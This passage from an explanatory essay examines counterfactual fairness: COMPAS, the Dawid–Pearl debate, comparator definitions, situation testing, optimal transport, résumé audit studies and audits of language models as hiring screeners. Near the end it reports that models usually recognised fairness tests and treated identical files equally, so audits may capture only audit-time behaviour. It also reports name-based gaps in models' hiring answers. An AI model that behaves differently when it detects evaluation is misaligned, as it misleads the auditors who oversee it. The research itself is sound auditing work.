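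The difference matters most in the bottom row. If no woman would have had a better record as a man, and worse records never lower scores, then being a man could not have lowered anybody's score. If a model of that kind fits the COMPAS data, the worst-case range for women with many priors and a felony includes zero, although the published interval does not. The sampling was also least stable for sex, where a probability of 0.31 in the data mostly ranged between 0.30 and 0.36 in the samples.

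For race, the effect is exactly zero, so COMPAS passes the test of counterfactual fairness. This zero follows from the diagram rather than from estimation. The diagram has no path of arrows from race to the score, so in every model that fits it, changing a defendant's race leaves the score unchanged. Yet African-American defendants received high scores 25 percentage points more often than others. Rho and colleagues attribute this gap to hidden common causes of race and score, suggesting the defendant's postcode as an example, and still consider the gap unfair.

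Other researchers would draw the arrows differently. In an example about policing, Kusner and colleagues have race influence where people live, because housing is segregated. Rho and colleagues open their own paper with a diagram in which race affects a defendant's prior record, since a biased judge may treat the same act more strictly. If the fitted diagram had contained a path like these from race to the score, some of the 25 points could have counted as an effect of race. Rho and colleagues acknowledge that another search algorithm might produce a somewhat different diagram. Because the zero depends on the diagram, it is a poor reason to clear the program of racial unfairness.

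### Are these claims testable at all?

Some statisticians think that quantities like these have no place in science. In *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, Dawid (2000) objected that we can never observe counterfactual outcomes or check our assumptions about them, even though our conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He later wrote of the "worrying metaphysical aspects" of popular approaches in *Probability, Causality And The Empirical World*. He proposed a rule he called Jeffreys's Law, by which models that no observation can tell apart should lead to the same conclusions. The sex-blind and reversing models break this rule because they lead to different conclusions even though no observation can tell them apart.

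Pearl replied that counterfactuals are shorthand for predictions. Ohm's law implies what the voltage across a resistor would have been with a different current, and nobody calls that metaphysics, although we can't run two currents through the resistor at once. Similarly, for Pearl, the claim that someone's headache went away because they took aspirin implies something about that person's next headache, so we can test it by following people through many headaches, provided they don't change in the meantime.

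He also argued to Dawid that mistakes in a counterfactual conclusion are harmless if it has no practical consequences, and that any consequences it does have give us a way to test it.

Neither reply helps Clara much. A patient can take aspirin for one headache and skip it for the next, but Clara can't apply for tenure as a man next year. The dilemma also leaves out conclusions that matter a great deal but are never tested. If a court ordered the university to compensate her, the payment would be a practical consequence, but it wouldn't show what would have happened to her as a man. Dawid's objection seems correct to me for a single past decision.

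There are still reasons to keep the vocabulary. Pearl reports that Dawid himself regards the question about the headache that has gone as valid and important. Dawid distrusts unobservable things like the four types in the hiring example, but by reasoning about them we learned that at least a third of the rejected women would have got the job as men. That conclusion depends on two success rates and the assumption about sex, and it holds for every value of $b$. Pearl makes a similar point about clinical trials in which some patients ignore their assigned treatment. Dawid accepts the bounds derived for such trials, but the cases at the ends of those bounds are people with fixed responses, an idea he rejects as fatalistic.

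The argument has continued for more than two decades. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), Dawid calls the use of counterfactuals by Pearl and others to choose treatments for individual patients "dangerously misguided". In *Treatment Effect*, Battey and Edgar restate the complaint that claims about unobservable things can never be falsified and so conflict with Karl Popper's account of science. Pearl had argued that Popper's account supported his own side, because scientists speculate freely and then test what follows.

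Kusner and colleagues cite Dawid and largely concede his point, which is why they call their equations conjectures. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022), a survey that Kusner and Silva co-wrote, likewise says that some causal assumptions can't be tested with any data. But Kusner and colleagues add in their 2017 paper that a conjecture can still be refuted if someone measures a previously hidden variable. At Hall and Moss's university, a list of who reviewed each file would refute the sex-blind model.

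If no such list can be found, Kusner and colleagues point to methods for making a program approximately fair under several rival models at once. This is a sensible precaution when designing a rule, but it doesn't help a woman the firm has already rejected. The rival models disagree about what would have happened to her, and the firm's records fit all of them.

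## How is a comparator found or built?

The records don't show what would have happened to Clara if she were a man, so anyone judging her complaint has to use a man's outcome instead. They need a rule for choosing him, and the choice of rule can determine the result of the complaint before anyone looks at how the university made its decision.

### Two definitions of a similar person

Alvarez and Ruggieri turn the choice between Mike and Vincent into two formal definitions. Both use a *distance function*, $d$, which takes two people's recorded features and returns a number. The number is smaller when the features are more alike, and 0 when they are identical.

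A *ceteris paribus* comparator (Latin for "other things being equal") matches the complainant on everything recorded except the protected attribute. If the complainant $i$ has features $x_i$ and attribute $a_i$, another person $i'$ qualifies when

$$d(x_i, x_{i'}) \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad a_i \ne a_{i'}.$$

The threshold $\epsilon$ is the amount of difference the tester will tolerate.

A *mutatis mutandis* comparator ("with the necessary changes made") has features adjusted for what the protected attribute did to the complainant's. The definition has the same form, except that the distance function, now written $\tilde d$, also takes the protected attribute into account. One way to build $\tilde d$ is to add a function $g$ that turns the complainant's record into the record she would have had in the other group. The tester then measures the ordinary distance from there:

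$$\tilde d\big((x_i, a_i), (x_{i'}, a_{i'})\big) = d\big(g(x_i, a_i),\, x_{i'}\big).$$

In Clara's case, the only feature is the number of papers, so $d$ can be the difference in that number and $g$ can add the assumed six papers.

| | Distance from Clara's 12 papers | Distance from her adjusted 18 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mike (12 papers) | 0 | 6 |
| Vincent (18 papers) | 6 | 0 |

If the threshold is below six, Mike is a comparator only under the ceteris paribus definition and Vincent only under the mutatis mutandis one. If it is six or more, both men qualify under both definitions. If sex had no effect on papers, $g$ would not change Clara's record and the two definitions would coincide.

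Real files have more than one feature, so somebody has to decide how many years of experience make up for a missing degree. Alvarez and Ruggieri don't recommend a particular distance function. They regard the choice as a normative one that the people involved have to agree on, and they cite Westen's argument that equality is a circular idea, because we have to say what makes two people equal before we can complain of unequal treatment. The mutatis mutandis definition has the same problem, since it needs a distance function in addition to $g$.

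### Situation testing

Because one refusal is weak evidence, *situation testing* uses many comparators. The name comes from a legal practice of sending matched testers to the same employer or landlord, and in 2011 Thanh and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm for decisions that somebody has already made. For a woman, it works like this:

1. Measure the distance between her record and everybody else's, ignoring sex.
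2. Take the $k$ nearest women and the $k$ nearest men.
3. Subtract the share of those men who were refused from the share of those women who were refused.
4. Check whether the difference could easily be due to chance.

The distance between two people is an average of their distances on each feature. For a number such as salary, the distance is the difference between their salaries divided by the range of salaries in the data. For a category such as occupation, it is 0 if the two people match and 1 if they don't.

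For the last step, let $r_w$ and $r_m$ be the two refusal rates. The tester calculates

$$(r_w - r_m) - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{r_w(1-r_w) + r_m(1-r_m)}{k}}$$

and calls the difference statistically significant at the 5 per cent level if the result is above zero. Suppose the decision-maker refused 90 per cent of the women and 80 per cent of the men. With 100 neighbours of each sex the result is about 0.02, which is significant. With 30 of each it is about −0.05, which isn't, although the rates are the same.

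*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) changes one step. The tester generates the woman's counterfactual record from a structural causal model and then looks for the $k$ men nearest to that record. The women are still the ones nearest to her actual record. In the paper's example, a bank refuses a loan to a woman who earns 35,000 dollars and has 7,048 in her account. Her counterfactual is a man who earns 50,796 dollars and has 13,852 in his account, so the tester compares women like her with men like him. For Clara, the tester would compare women with about 12 papers to men with about 18.

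The model generates a fictitious man, whose profile is used to select the records of real men. The refusal rates are calculated from those records.

### The law school experiment

Alvarez and Ruggieri tried both methods on the records of 21,790 people, of whom 43.8 per cent were women and 16.1 per cent were not white. The data come from a survey by the US Law School Admission Council that Kusner and colleagues had used before them. The people in it were students at 163 law schools. Alvarez and Ruggieri treat them as applicants to one top school, and they wrote the school's admission rule themselves:

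$$0.6 \times \text{grade average} + 0.4 \times \text{LSAT score} > 20.8.$$

The grade average runs up to 4 and the LSAT, the entrance test, up to 48. The rule admits only 505 people.

In practice the rule is close to a cut-off on the LSAT, even though it gives grades the larger weight, because grades and LSAT scores are on different scales. A whole grade point adds 0.6 to the total, the same as one and a half LSAT points, and even an applicant with perfect grades needs an LSAT score above 46.

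In the assumed causal graph, race and sex affect grades and LSAT scores, which in turn affect the decision. Race and sex have no direct effect on the decision. The equations are additive, so group membership shifts every member's scores by the same amount. The rest of each score belongs to the individual and stays the same in the counterfactual.

The methods flagged these numbers of people as possible victims of discrimination:

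| | Situation testing | Counterfactual situation testing |
|---|---|---|
| Race, $k=25$ | 40 | 296 |
| Race, $k=100$ | 64 | 400 |
| Sex, $k=25$ | 117 | 106 |
| Sex, $k=100$ | 258 | 296 |

These figures include every case where the difference in refusal rates was above zero. In *Mutatis Mutandis*, Alvarez and Ruggieri describe the test as requiring statistical significance, but the fuller tables in their 2025 paper give lower numbers for the significant cases. At $k=100$, these were 47 and 391 by race, and 124 and 221 by sex.

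Even a significant difference doesn't mean much here, because the school refuses nearly everyone. Often all 100 of a woman's female neighbours will have been refused, and the difference is then significant under the formula above if the school admitted just three of the 100 men. But if three admissions fell at random among those 200 people, all three would go to men about one time in eight. That difference would not be significant under an exact test, and Alvarez and Ruggieri mention exact methods as an alternative for small samples.

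The gap for race is large because the model gives every non-white applicant extra points, so the white neighbours it finds have higher scores and are admitted more often. It adds little for sex. When Kusner and colleagues fitted a similar model, the weights connecting sex to the LSAT were 1.1 for both men and women, so a woman's generated counterpart is almost a copy of her. The two methods therefore search among nearly the same men, and small chance differences determine which one flags more people. The order reverses at $k=25$, and among significant cases ordinary situation testing is also ahead at $k=15$ (57 against 43) and $k=250$ (366 against 341). Alvarez and Ruggieri report that the counterfactual version finds more cases. That is true for race at every $k$ they tried, but I don't think the results support it for sex.

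Nobody knows how many of these applicants a school would have admitted had they been white or male, so the flags can't be checked against true cases. Finding 400 cases rather than 64 therefore doesn't show that a method is better. Assuming a larger effect of race on LSAT scores would have raised the count, and flagging every applicant would have produced the highest count of all.

The rule ignores sex, so a man and a woman with the same two scores always get the same decision, and a perfect ceteris paribus comparator would never reveal a difference. Yet situation testing flagged 258 women. If the question is whether equal records get equal decisions, these are false alarms, and they arise because the neighbours are only roughly equal. The distance function gives the full range of grades as much weight as the full range of LSAT scores, while the school's rule depends mostly on the LSAT. A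 man with the woman's grades and two more LSAT points therefore counts as close to her, but he may be on the other side of the cut-off. The number of women flagged rises with the size of the neighbourhood, from 117 at $k=25$ to 492 at $k=500$. Alvarez and Ruggieri point out that as $k$ grows, the difference approaches the plain gap in refusal rates between the two groups.

The better evidence for the counterfactual version comes from simulated data. Alvarez and Ruggieri generated 5,000 loan applications and built in a bias against women by lowering their salaries and account balances. With 15 neighbours, the counterfactual version flagged 288 of the 1,712 women, while the ordinary version flagged 55. But the researchers could give the method the structure that had produced the data, and a tribunal would not have that structure.

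Among complainants who are both female and non-white, the counterfactual version at $k=100$ flagged 20 when it tested race and sex separately and required a difference on both, and 160 when it treated "non-white woman" as a single attribute. The combined test also uses different comparators, drawn from everybody who is not a non-white woman, including white women and non-white men. For those whom only the combined test flagged at $k=15$, the separate test for sex found almost no difference in refusal rates, with 96 per cent for the women and 94 per cent for the men. A woman who had to prove both claims separately would therefore have failed on the sex claim.

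### How a counterfactually fair decision still gets flagged

If motherhood reduced Clara's output by only two papers, she would have had 14 as a man and the university would still have refused her, so her sex made no difference to the decision.

Counterfactual situation testing with four neighbours of each sex flags Clara because the refusal rate is 100 per cent among the women and 50 per cent among the men. The women nearest to her have 11, 12, 12 and 13 papers, and the university refused them all tenure. The men nearest to her generated record have 13, 14, 15 and 16 papers, and the university gave two of them tenure.

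Alvarez and Ruggieri prove that neither result implies the other. A person can pass the direct comparison with her counterfactual and still be flagged by the neighbourhood method, usually because the counterfactual is just below the cut-off and some of its neighbours are above it. She can also fail the direct comparison and not be flagged, if the two neighbourhoods have similar refusal rates. In the law school data, the rule refused 231 non-white applicants whose generated white counterparts it would have admitted, and 56 women whose male counterparts it would have admitted. At $k=100$, the neighbourhood method flagged 400 non-white applicants and 296 women.

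The method tests everyone in the protected group, whatever decision they received, so some of the people it flagged had not been refused. In the loan simulation, it flagged women who had not failed the direct comparison, and many of them had records like those of women the bank accepted.

Alvarez and Ruggieri defend the flags by arguing that one comparison may not be representative and that courts expect some measure of uncertainty. Looking at men on both sides of the cut-off makes some sense if the true penalty might be four papers rather than two, since a male Clara might then have had 16 papers. But then the width of the search should depend on how uncertain the penalty is, which $k$ doesn't reflect. The statistical test measures how much the neighbours' decisions vary but treats the generated record as exact, even though the university's lawyer would attack that record first.

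### Pairing whole groups

Nearest-neighbour methods find comparators for each complainant separately, so one man may be the comparator for dozens of women. Other methods pair the two groups all at once using *optimal transport*, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement, like reshaping a pile of sand.

An example with four people shows the difference. The women are Clara, with 12 papers, and a colleague, with 6. The men are Mike, with 12, and Vincent, with 18. A pair's mismatch is the square of the difference between their paper counts.

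| Pairing | Cost with squared differences | Cost with plain differences |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague with Mike, Clara with Vincent | 36 + 36 = 72 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Colleague with Vincent, Clara with Mike | 144 + 0 = 144 | 12 + 0 = 12 |

Clara's nearest man is Mike, but the pairing with the smallest total squared difference matches her with Vincent, because someone has to be paired with him and the colleague is even further from him than Clara is. This method doesn't require assuming a six-paper penalty, but its result depends on squaring the differences. With unsquared differences, the two pairings tie.

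*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) applied this to auditing decision programs. The method pairs each woman with a man, runs the program on both, and collects the women whose results differ from their partners' into a *flipset*. Among 10,000 women in simulated hiring data, the program rejected 715 whose partners it hired, and hired 1,215 whose partners it rejected. Hiring rates were nearly equal, at 30 per cent for women and 27 per cent for men. The program was using hair length as a stand-in for sex, so it penalised women with short hair and rewarded women with long hair. Comparing hiring rates would have missed this, as it missed Hall and Moss.

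An individual's partner can depend heavily on who else is in the data, though. Black and colleagues held one person fixed, redrew everybody else 100 times, and found that the exact optimal pairing kept giving that person very different partners. They instead used a neural-network approximation, which varies less but has its own errors. When they used it to pair two groups drawn from the same distribution, where nobody's result should have changed, it still put 167 people in one half of the flipset and 148 in the other.

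Black and colleagues do not claim that group membership caused the differences they find. They compared their method, FlipTest, with a causal one on the law school data, using a program that predicts whether a student will finish the first year in the top half of the class. The causal model of Kusner and colleagues identified 811 Black applicants who would have received a better prediction as white applicants, and FlipTest identified 835. Neither method identified anyone who would have received a worse prediction. The totals are close, but the two sets do not contain all the same people, and the FlipTest set leaned towards applicants with higher grades and test scores. An auditor can accept this difference, but the close totals do not help an applicant who is in only one of the sets.

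There are two arguments for using optimal transport, which minimizes the total difference between paired people, to estimate what would have happened to someone. The first is that its comparators are realistic. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2021) points out that changing only the sex in the file of a man 190 centimetres tall produces a woman of the same height, which is far more unusual for a woman than for a man. Transport avoids this because every comparator it produces looks like a real member of the other group. The second is that, for some causal models, including common linear ones with additive errors, the same paper proves that optimal transport gives exactly the same counterfactuals as the model. *Fairness Through Matching* (2025) has a similar result for groups with bell-shaped distributions. Both results assume a causal model of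 the right kind, so they show when transport would be correct but not whether it is correct for a given set of records.

### What the pairing rule assumes

With a single feature, optimal transport with squared costs amounts to a rule about rank. *Optimal Transport on Categorical Data for Counterfactuals* (2025) gives it as

$$T = F_1^{-1} \circ F_0.$$

Here $F_0$ turns a person's score into their rank within their own group, and $F_1^{-1}$ gives the score with the same rank in the other group. The comparator for a woman who has published more than 84 per cent of women have is a man who has published more than 84 per cent of men have. This is *rank preservation*, the assumption under which Vincent is Clara's comparator.

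Suppose women average 12 papers with a standard deviation of 3, men average 18 with a standard deviation of 6, and both distributions are bell-shaped. A woman with 15 papers is one standard deviation above the women's average. If ranks are preserved, she would have had $18 + 6 = 24$ papers as a man. If ranks are reversed, so that the most productive women would have been the least productive men, she would have had $18 - 6 = 12$. If the two ranks are unrelated, she could have had any man's count, and her expected count is the men's average of 18.

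| Pairing rule | Woman with 15 papers | Clara, with 12 | Woman with 9 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks preserved | 24 | 18 | 12 |
| Ranks reversed | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| Ranks unrelated | 18 on average | 18 on average | 18 on average |

Every row reproduces the men's average of 18 and standard deviation of 6, so the group data fit all three rules equally well. The data can still exclude other rules, such as the fixed penalty used for Clara until now, because adding six papers to every woman's record gives the right average but a standard deviation of 3 instead of 6.

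This is the problem of the two explanations for the same frequencies again, now with numbers in place of yes-or-no decisions. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, shows how easily it goes unnoticed. In one example, a medical outcome $Y$ depends on a dose $t$ through an average response $m(t)$ and a personal term $U$ that is as likely to be positive as negative. One model is

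$$Y = m(t) + U,$$

and another uses $+U$ for doses below 5 and $-U$ for doses above 5. Any randomised trial would give the same results under both. But a patient who does better than average on a dose of 4 would also do better than average on a dose of 6 in the first model, and worse than average in the second. In the second model, raising the dose can therefore harm some patients even though it improves the average.

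The first model has the additive form that researchers use by default, which assumes rank preservation whether or not they intend it. The law school equations are also additive. De Lara thinks this assumption can only be a choice, and proposes separating it from everything the data can settle. The analyst first converts each group's scores to a common bell-shaped scale, which requires only data, and then states how a person's position on that scale in one group relates to their position in the other. The second step doesn't change the group distributions, so anyone who disagrees with the analyst's choice can change that step alone.

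A complete reversal of publication ranks is hard to believe, because whatever makes a woman productive, such as talent or good co-authors, would presumably have helped her as a man. Perfect preservation of ranks isn't very plausible either, because it doesn't allow for differences in luck or for motherhood to reduce some women's output much more than others'.

With several features, people no longer have a single rank. If one applicant has better grades and another a better test score, somebody must decide what it means for them to keep their order. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) extends ranks to many features with a gradual flow from one distribution to the other that keeps people from overtaking each other. *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (2024) uses a causal graph to split the problem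 into steps, moving an applicant's grades first and then the LSAT score given the new grades. *Optimal Transport on Categorical Data for Counterfactuals* handles features with no order, such as occupation, by representing each category as a set of shares that add up to one.

On the law school data, the sequential method, ordinary optimal transport and an earlier quantile method called Fairadapt gave similar results overall. These results don't independently confirm each other, because all three methods carry a person's relative position over to the other group in some form. If ranks are not preserved, all three will be wrong.

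Generali Lince and colleagues are an exception because they redraw a student's luck when they switch the student's group. The student keeps the same ability, but their rank among students of that ability in one group is unrelated to their rank in the other. Two students with equal ability and very different marks therefore have the same range of possible counterfactual records.

### What has to hold for one person to stand in for another

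Four assumptions do the work in these methods, and a ceteris paribus comparator needs fewer of them than a mutatis mutandis one.

The file must not leave out any relevant difference between Clara and her comparator. For Mike, a relevant difference is anything else that the university took into account. If the university looks only at the number of papers, there is no such difference. The condition is much harder to meet for Vincent, because he must also match Clara in whatever would have shaped her record had she been a man, such as her field, her co-authors and her talent. Alvarez and Ruggieri assume that their data contain all the common causes that matter, an assumption they call "particularly deceitful" because it is so difficult to test.

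There must also be enough similar people. A nearest-neighbour search always returns $k$ people, however far away they are, unless the tester sets a maximum distance. The law school data contain about 3,500 non-white applicants, so a neighbourhood of 500 includes one in seven of them, and many of those won't resemble the complainant. A generated record may also resemble hardly any real people. If a mother had 40 papers and the model adjusted the count to 46, there might be no man at the university to compare her with.

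A mutatis mutandis comparator built from a structural model needs a correct causal graph as well. Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that there is no true graph to check against and treat the graph as a view of the problem that the parties agree on. That might work when a company audits its own program, but in a lawsuit the university has a strong reason not to agree. Alvarez and Ruggieri also concede that their test can sound like a "self-fulfilling prophecy", since a graph in which race lowers test scores, combined with a rule that relies on those scores, will tend to produce flags. FlipTest needs no causal graph, but without one its results are not evidence about causes.

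Finally, a comparator needs a pairing rule, which matters more for some complainants than for others. Suppose the men's publication figures above show what the women as a group would have published as men, and the university still requires 15 papers. If the numbers of papers a person would publish as a woman and as a man are jointly normal, a single correlation describes the link between them. It is 1 when ranks are preserved and −1 when they are reversed. The table gives the chance that each woman would have got tenure as a man.

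| Correlation | Clara, with 12 papers | Woman with 9 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (preserved) | 100% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 50% |
| 0 (unrelated) | 69% | 69% |
| −1 (reversed) | 100% | 100% |

Clara is at the women's average, so her chance is at least 69 per cent whatever the correlation. Her colleague with nine papers was refused under the same rule, but the colleague's chance could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

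## Can the same person, or the same file, be put through the decision twice?

Clara's colleague with nine papers went through the university's decision only once, so nobody can tell what her chance of tenure would have been as a man. If she could go through it again as a man, there would be no need for a pairing rule. Researchers have come fairly close to this by sending employers invented applications under different names, by rerunning computer programs on altered files, and by following real people whom employers came to see as a different sex or race.

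### The same résumé under another name

An audit study presents decision-makers with applications that differ only in a sign of group membership. In the best-known one, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered 1,323 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. Most employers received two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. The researchers randomly chose one résumé from each pair to carry a distinctively African-American name, such as Lakisha Washington, and gave the others names like Emily Walsh. They then counted the calls and emails inviting applicants to an interview.

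Résumés with White names got a callback 9.65 per cent of the time, and those with African-American names 6.45 per cent. The names were assigned to the résumés at random, so the gap of 3.2 points is due to the names.

But no employer saw the same résumé under both names. Each employer received résumés describing different people, and a given résumé went to one employer as Emily's and to another as Lakisha's. So nobody knows what an employer who ignored Lakisha would have done with the same résumé under Emily's name. The fundamental problem of causal inference still applies, and the 3.2 points are an average over employers and résumés.

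We can use the formula from the hiring example to work out how little this average reveals about one applicant. Of the applications that failed under an African-American name, between 3.4 and 10.3 per cent would have succeeded under a White one. At least 89 per cent would have failed under either name, because employers ignored nearly everybody. Yet of the applications that succeeded under a White name, at least a third would have failed under an African-American one. Discrimination on this scale does a lot of damage, but any one rejected applicant would still find it hard to prove.

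Looking at individual employers is of limited help. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that 111 employers favoured the White names and 46 favoured the African-American names, but some employers in each group may have liked the résumé itself rather than the name on it.

Researchers can learn more about employers from larger experiments, which send each company many applications. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 companies and found that distinctively Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. The gap varied widely between companies. Kline and colleagues attribute nearly half of the lost contacts to the worst fifth of companies, and they identify 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants.

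They found no significant average gap between the sexes, but the gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies. Some companies favoured women and others favoured men, as Hall and Moss did to a greater degree. Park and Oh (2025), in *Getting a Foot in the Door*, pooled 37 American audits covering 243,202 applications. They also found no significant gap between the sexes overall, but important differences between occupations.

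The racial gap in callbacks also varies by type of job. Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, sent 36,880 applications from invented new graduates to 9,220 advertisements. Black men's callback rate was 5.1 percentage points below White men's in management jobs and 1.7 points below in office and administrative jobs. A complainant who knows the company and the type of job can therefore use a more relevant average, but it does not show what would have happened in their own case.

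### Heckman's objection

Other audits send people instead of written applications. Researchers train a Black tester and a White tester to present themselves alike, and both apply for the same job. The employer makes two decisions, but about two different people.

The economist James Heckman reviewed three such audits in *Detecting Discrimination* (1998). In Washington, only the White tester got the job in 46 of 241 attempts, and only the Black tester in 14. In Chicago the figures were 19 and 9 out of 197, and in Denver 7 and 12 out of 145. Heckman stresses how often employers treated both testers the same and sees at most a slight preference for White applicants. This understates the Washington result. In 141 of the 181 cases of equal treatment there, neither tester got the job, so those cases are little evidence of whom the employer preferred. In the 100 cases where at least one tester was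 hired, the White tester alone got the job 46 times.

Heckman's deeper objection concerns qualities that the researchers can't match. Suppose an employer hires anyone whose unseen quality exceeds a bar 2 units above the average. The bar is the same for both groups and so is the average, but quality has a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 2 in the other. If quality follows a bell curve, these are the shares who pass:

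| Position of the bar | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units above the average | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 1 unit above the average | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| 2 units below the average | 97.7% | 84.1% |

In the first row, the more varied group succeeds seven times as often, even though the employer applies the same standard to everyone. In the last row, the less varied group has the advantage. Candidates with stronger visible qualifications need less unseen quality to be hired, so researchers effectively change the hiring threshold when they choose those qualifications. An audit could therefore find discrimination against either group, or hide it, depending on how qualified its testers look.

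The objection applies differently to paper applications, because the employer can't see the missing quality either. In 2012 Neumark pointed out in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* that all employers should then make the same choice between two identical files. They don't, possibly because each employer guesses at the missing quality and the guesses vary more for one group.

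An employer who guesses like this is still using the name. If the guess costs Lakisha an interview, she would have got it as Emily. The name still has an effect, so the objection only concerns whether to call the employer's behaviour discrimination. That may matter in court, since Neumark knows of no legal writing that treats assumptions about a group's variance as discriminatory. The objection is stronger against studies with live testers, because the tester who got the job may have been better at interviews for reasons unrelated to race.

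### Neumark's correction

Neumark's solution is to vary the quality of the résumés and measure how strongly each group's success rate responds. In the table above, suppose the researchers improve every résumé by one unit, which moves the bar from 2 units above the average to 1. The bar's distance from the average then falls from 2 standard deviations to 1 in the first group, and from 1 to 0.5 in the second.

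The same improvement moved the second group half as far, so its standard deviation must be twice as large. Its bar was therefore 1 × 2 = 2 units above the average. This is the same as the first group's bar, so the employer did not discriminate. If the second group's bar had been 3 units above the average, the employer would have required one more unit of quality from that group than from the first.

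Bertrand and Mullainathan's data suit this method because their study included both stronger and weaker résumés. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.50 to 10.79 per cent under White names, but only from 6.19 to 6.70 per cent under African-American names. In one version of his analysis, Neumark estimated that unseen quality varied 1.37 times as much among Black applicants as among White applicants, though the difference from 1 was not statistically significant. He then split the effect of race on callbacks into a reduction of 8.6 percentage points from employers' lower valuation of Black applicants and an increase of 6.2 points from the greater variation.

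On this reading, the raw gap understates discrimination. But the 8.6-point figure is a slope, measured at the average application and extended well beyond it. It can't be a literal count of lost callbacks, because the average callback rate in the experiment was only 8.0 per cent. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from about 1 to 16 points.

The correction assumes that employers value a better résumé equally whichever name is on it. If they instead discount every credential by the same proportion when it belongs to a Black applicant, callback rates would look as if unseen quality varied differently in the two groups, even if it didn't. Neumark tests whether the responses to different credentials all differ between the groups by the same ratio. The data don't reject this, but a uniform discount would also pass the test. He concedes that passing isn't decisive, but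 thinks such a discount is unlikely when a study includes many credentials.

In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, Neumark and Rich (2016) re-examined a wider set of experiments and found that the evidence on hiring was less clear than the original studies had suggested.

### Running a program again

A computer program can decide on the same file repeatedly. We can run it on a woman's application, change "female" to "male" and run it again. If the program doesn't change between runs and keeps no record of the first, we observe both outputs. This is the closest anyone gets to filling in the missing half of Holland's table.

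Clara's university could turn its tenure rule into such a program. The program would refuse tenure to both a woman and a man with 12 papers, so we could settle that comparison without Mike. We could also enter 13, 14 and 15 papers and find that the program first grants tenure at 15. The only remaining dispute would be whether Clara would have published at least three more papers as a man, which we can't answer by running the program.

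Some programs give different answers to the same file. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have a *temperature* setting that controls how randomly they choose words. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, set it to zero and treated the answers as deterministic. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, warn that a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers, partly because some providers add randomness that users can't control. If the answer changes when a tester changes the name, the tester should therefore also run the unaltered file several times. If those answers vary too, the tester can compare only the chance of a yes under each name.

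### Language models as hiring managers

Gao and colleagues gave 14 language models pairs of applicant profiles for real American job advertisements. The profiles in each pair differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or distinctively White. Each model judged each profile separately, answering yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview, for 24,024 pairs in all.

The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, answered yes for White names 2.1 percentage points more often. Every model from 2024 or later either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. Similarly, the oldest model favoured men and most of the others favoured women. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but the older generation consists of one model. They also say that the oldest model's racial gap exceeds the human gap in the Kline experiment,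 which they give as 1.6 points. Kline and colleagues' own abstract gives 2.1 points, which makes the two gaps practically equal.

The pair counts are more interesting than the averages for anyone asking about an individual. With human employers we could only put bounds on how many applicants would have had a different result under another name, but here the researchers could count them. Gao and colleagues give both counts for GPT-3.5-turbo, and the counts for Llama-3.1-8B can be calculated from the total and the gap.

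| | GPT-3.5-turbo | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the White name got a yes | 953 | about 1,460 |
| Only the Black name got a yes | 443 | about 2,180 |
| Pairs with different answers | 1,396 (5.8%) | 3,643 (15.2%) |
| Average gap | 2.1 points for White names | 3.0 points for Black names |

Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names more than any other model in the test, but it still rejected about 1,460 profiles under a Black name that it accepted under a White name. A Black applicant in one of those pairs could show that the White name would have got the interview, even though the model favoured Black names on average. Every model from 2024 onwards, including those with no significant gap, gave different answers in at least 547 pairs.

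Some of these reversals may not be due to race. Some answers might also change by chance, or because Emily was changed to Anne. Measuring how often answers change when one White name is swapped for another would give a baseline to subtract.

Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, using 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, under 40 names. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked them four at a time. Some rankings included only names from a single group, to show how large a difference the design produces without any demographic contrast.

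None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was within about half a point in either direction. There was weak evidence that Black applicants received higher ratings, by 0.047 on the five-point scale. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any demographic difference Vohra and Ravikiran measured in the rankings.

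They also found that the models usually recognised the test. When four identical applications appeared side by side under names from different racial groups, every model ranked them equal. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. An auditor who makes the files identical may therefore learn only how a model behaves when it can recognise an audit. Vohra and Ravikiran addressed this by also using applications of varying quality, but those rankings don't compare the same file with itself.

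Other tests have found different patterns. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models scoring about 361,000 randomised résumés gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested models from 2024 and earlier on 120 real résumés. The models were 14 per cent more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, yet most of them offered women slightly less pay.

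These results don't necessarily contradict one another, since the researchers used different models, names, questions and files. But they do mean that a finding about one model is poor evidence about another. An applicant rejected by a program therefore needs somebody to rerun the same version of it, with the employer's instructions, on the applicant's own file.

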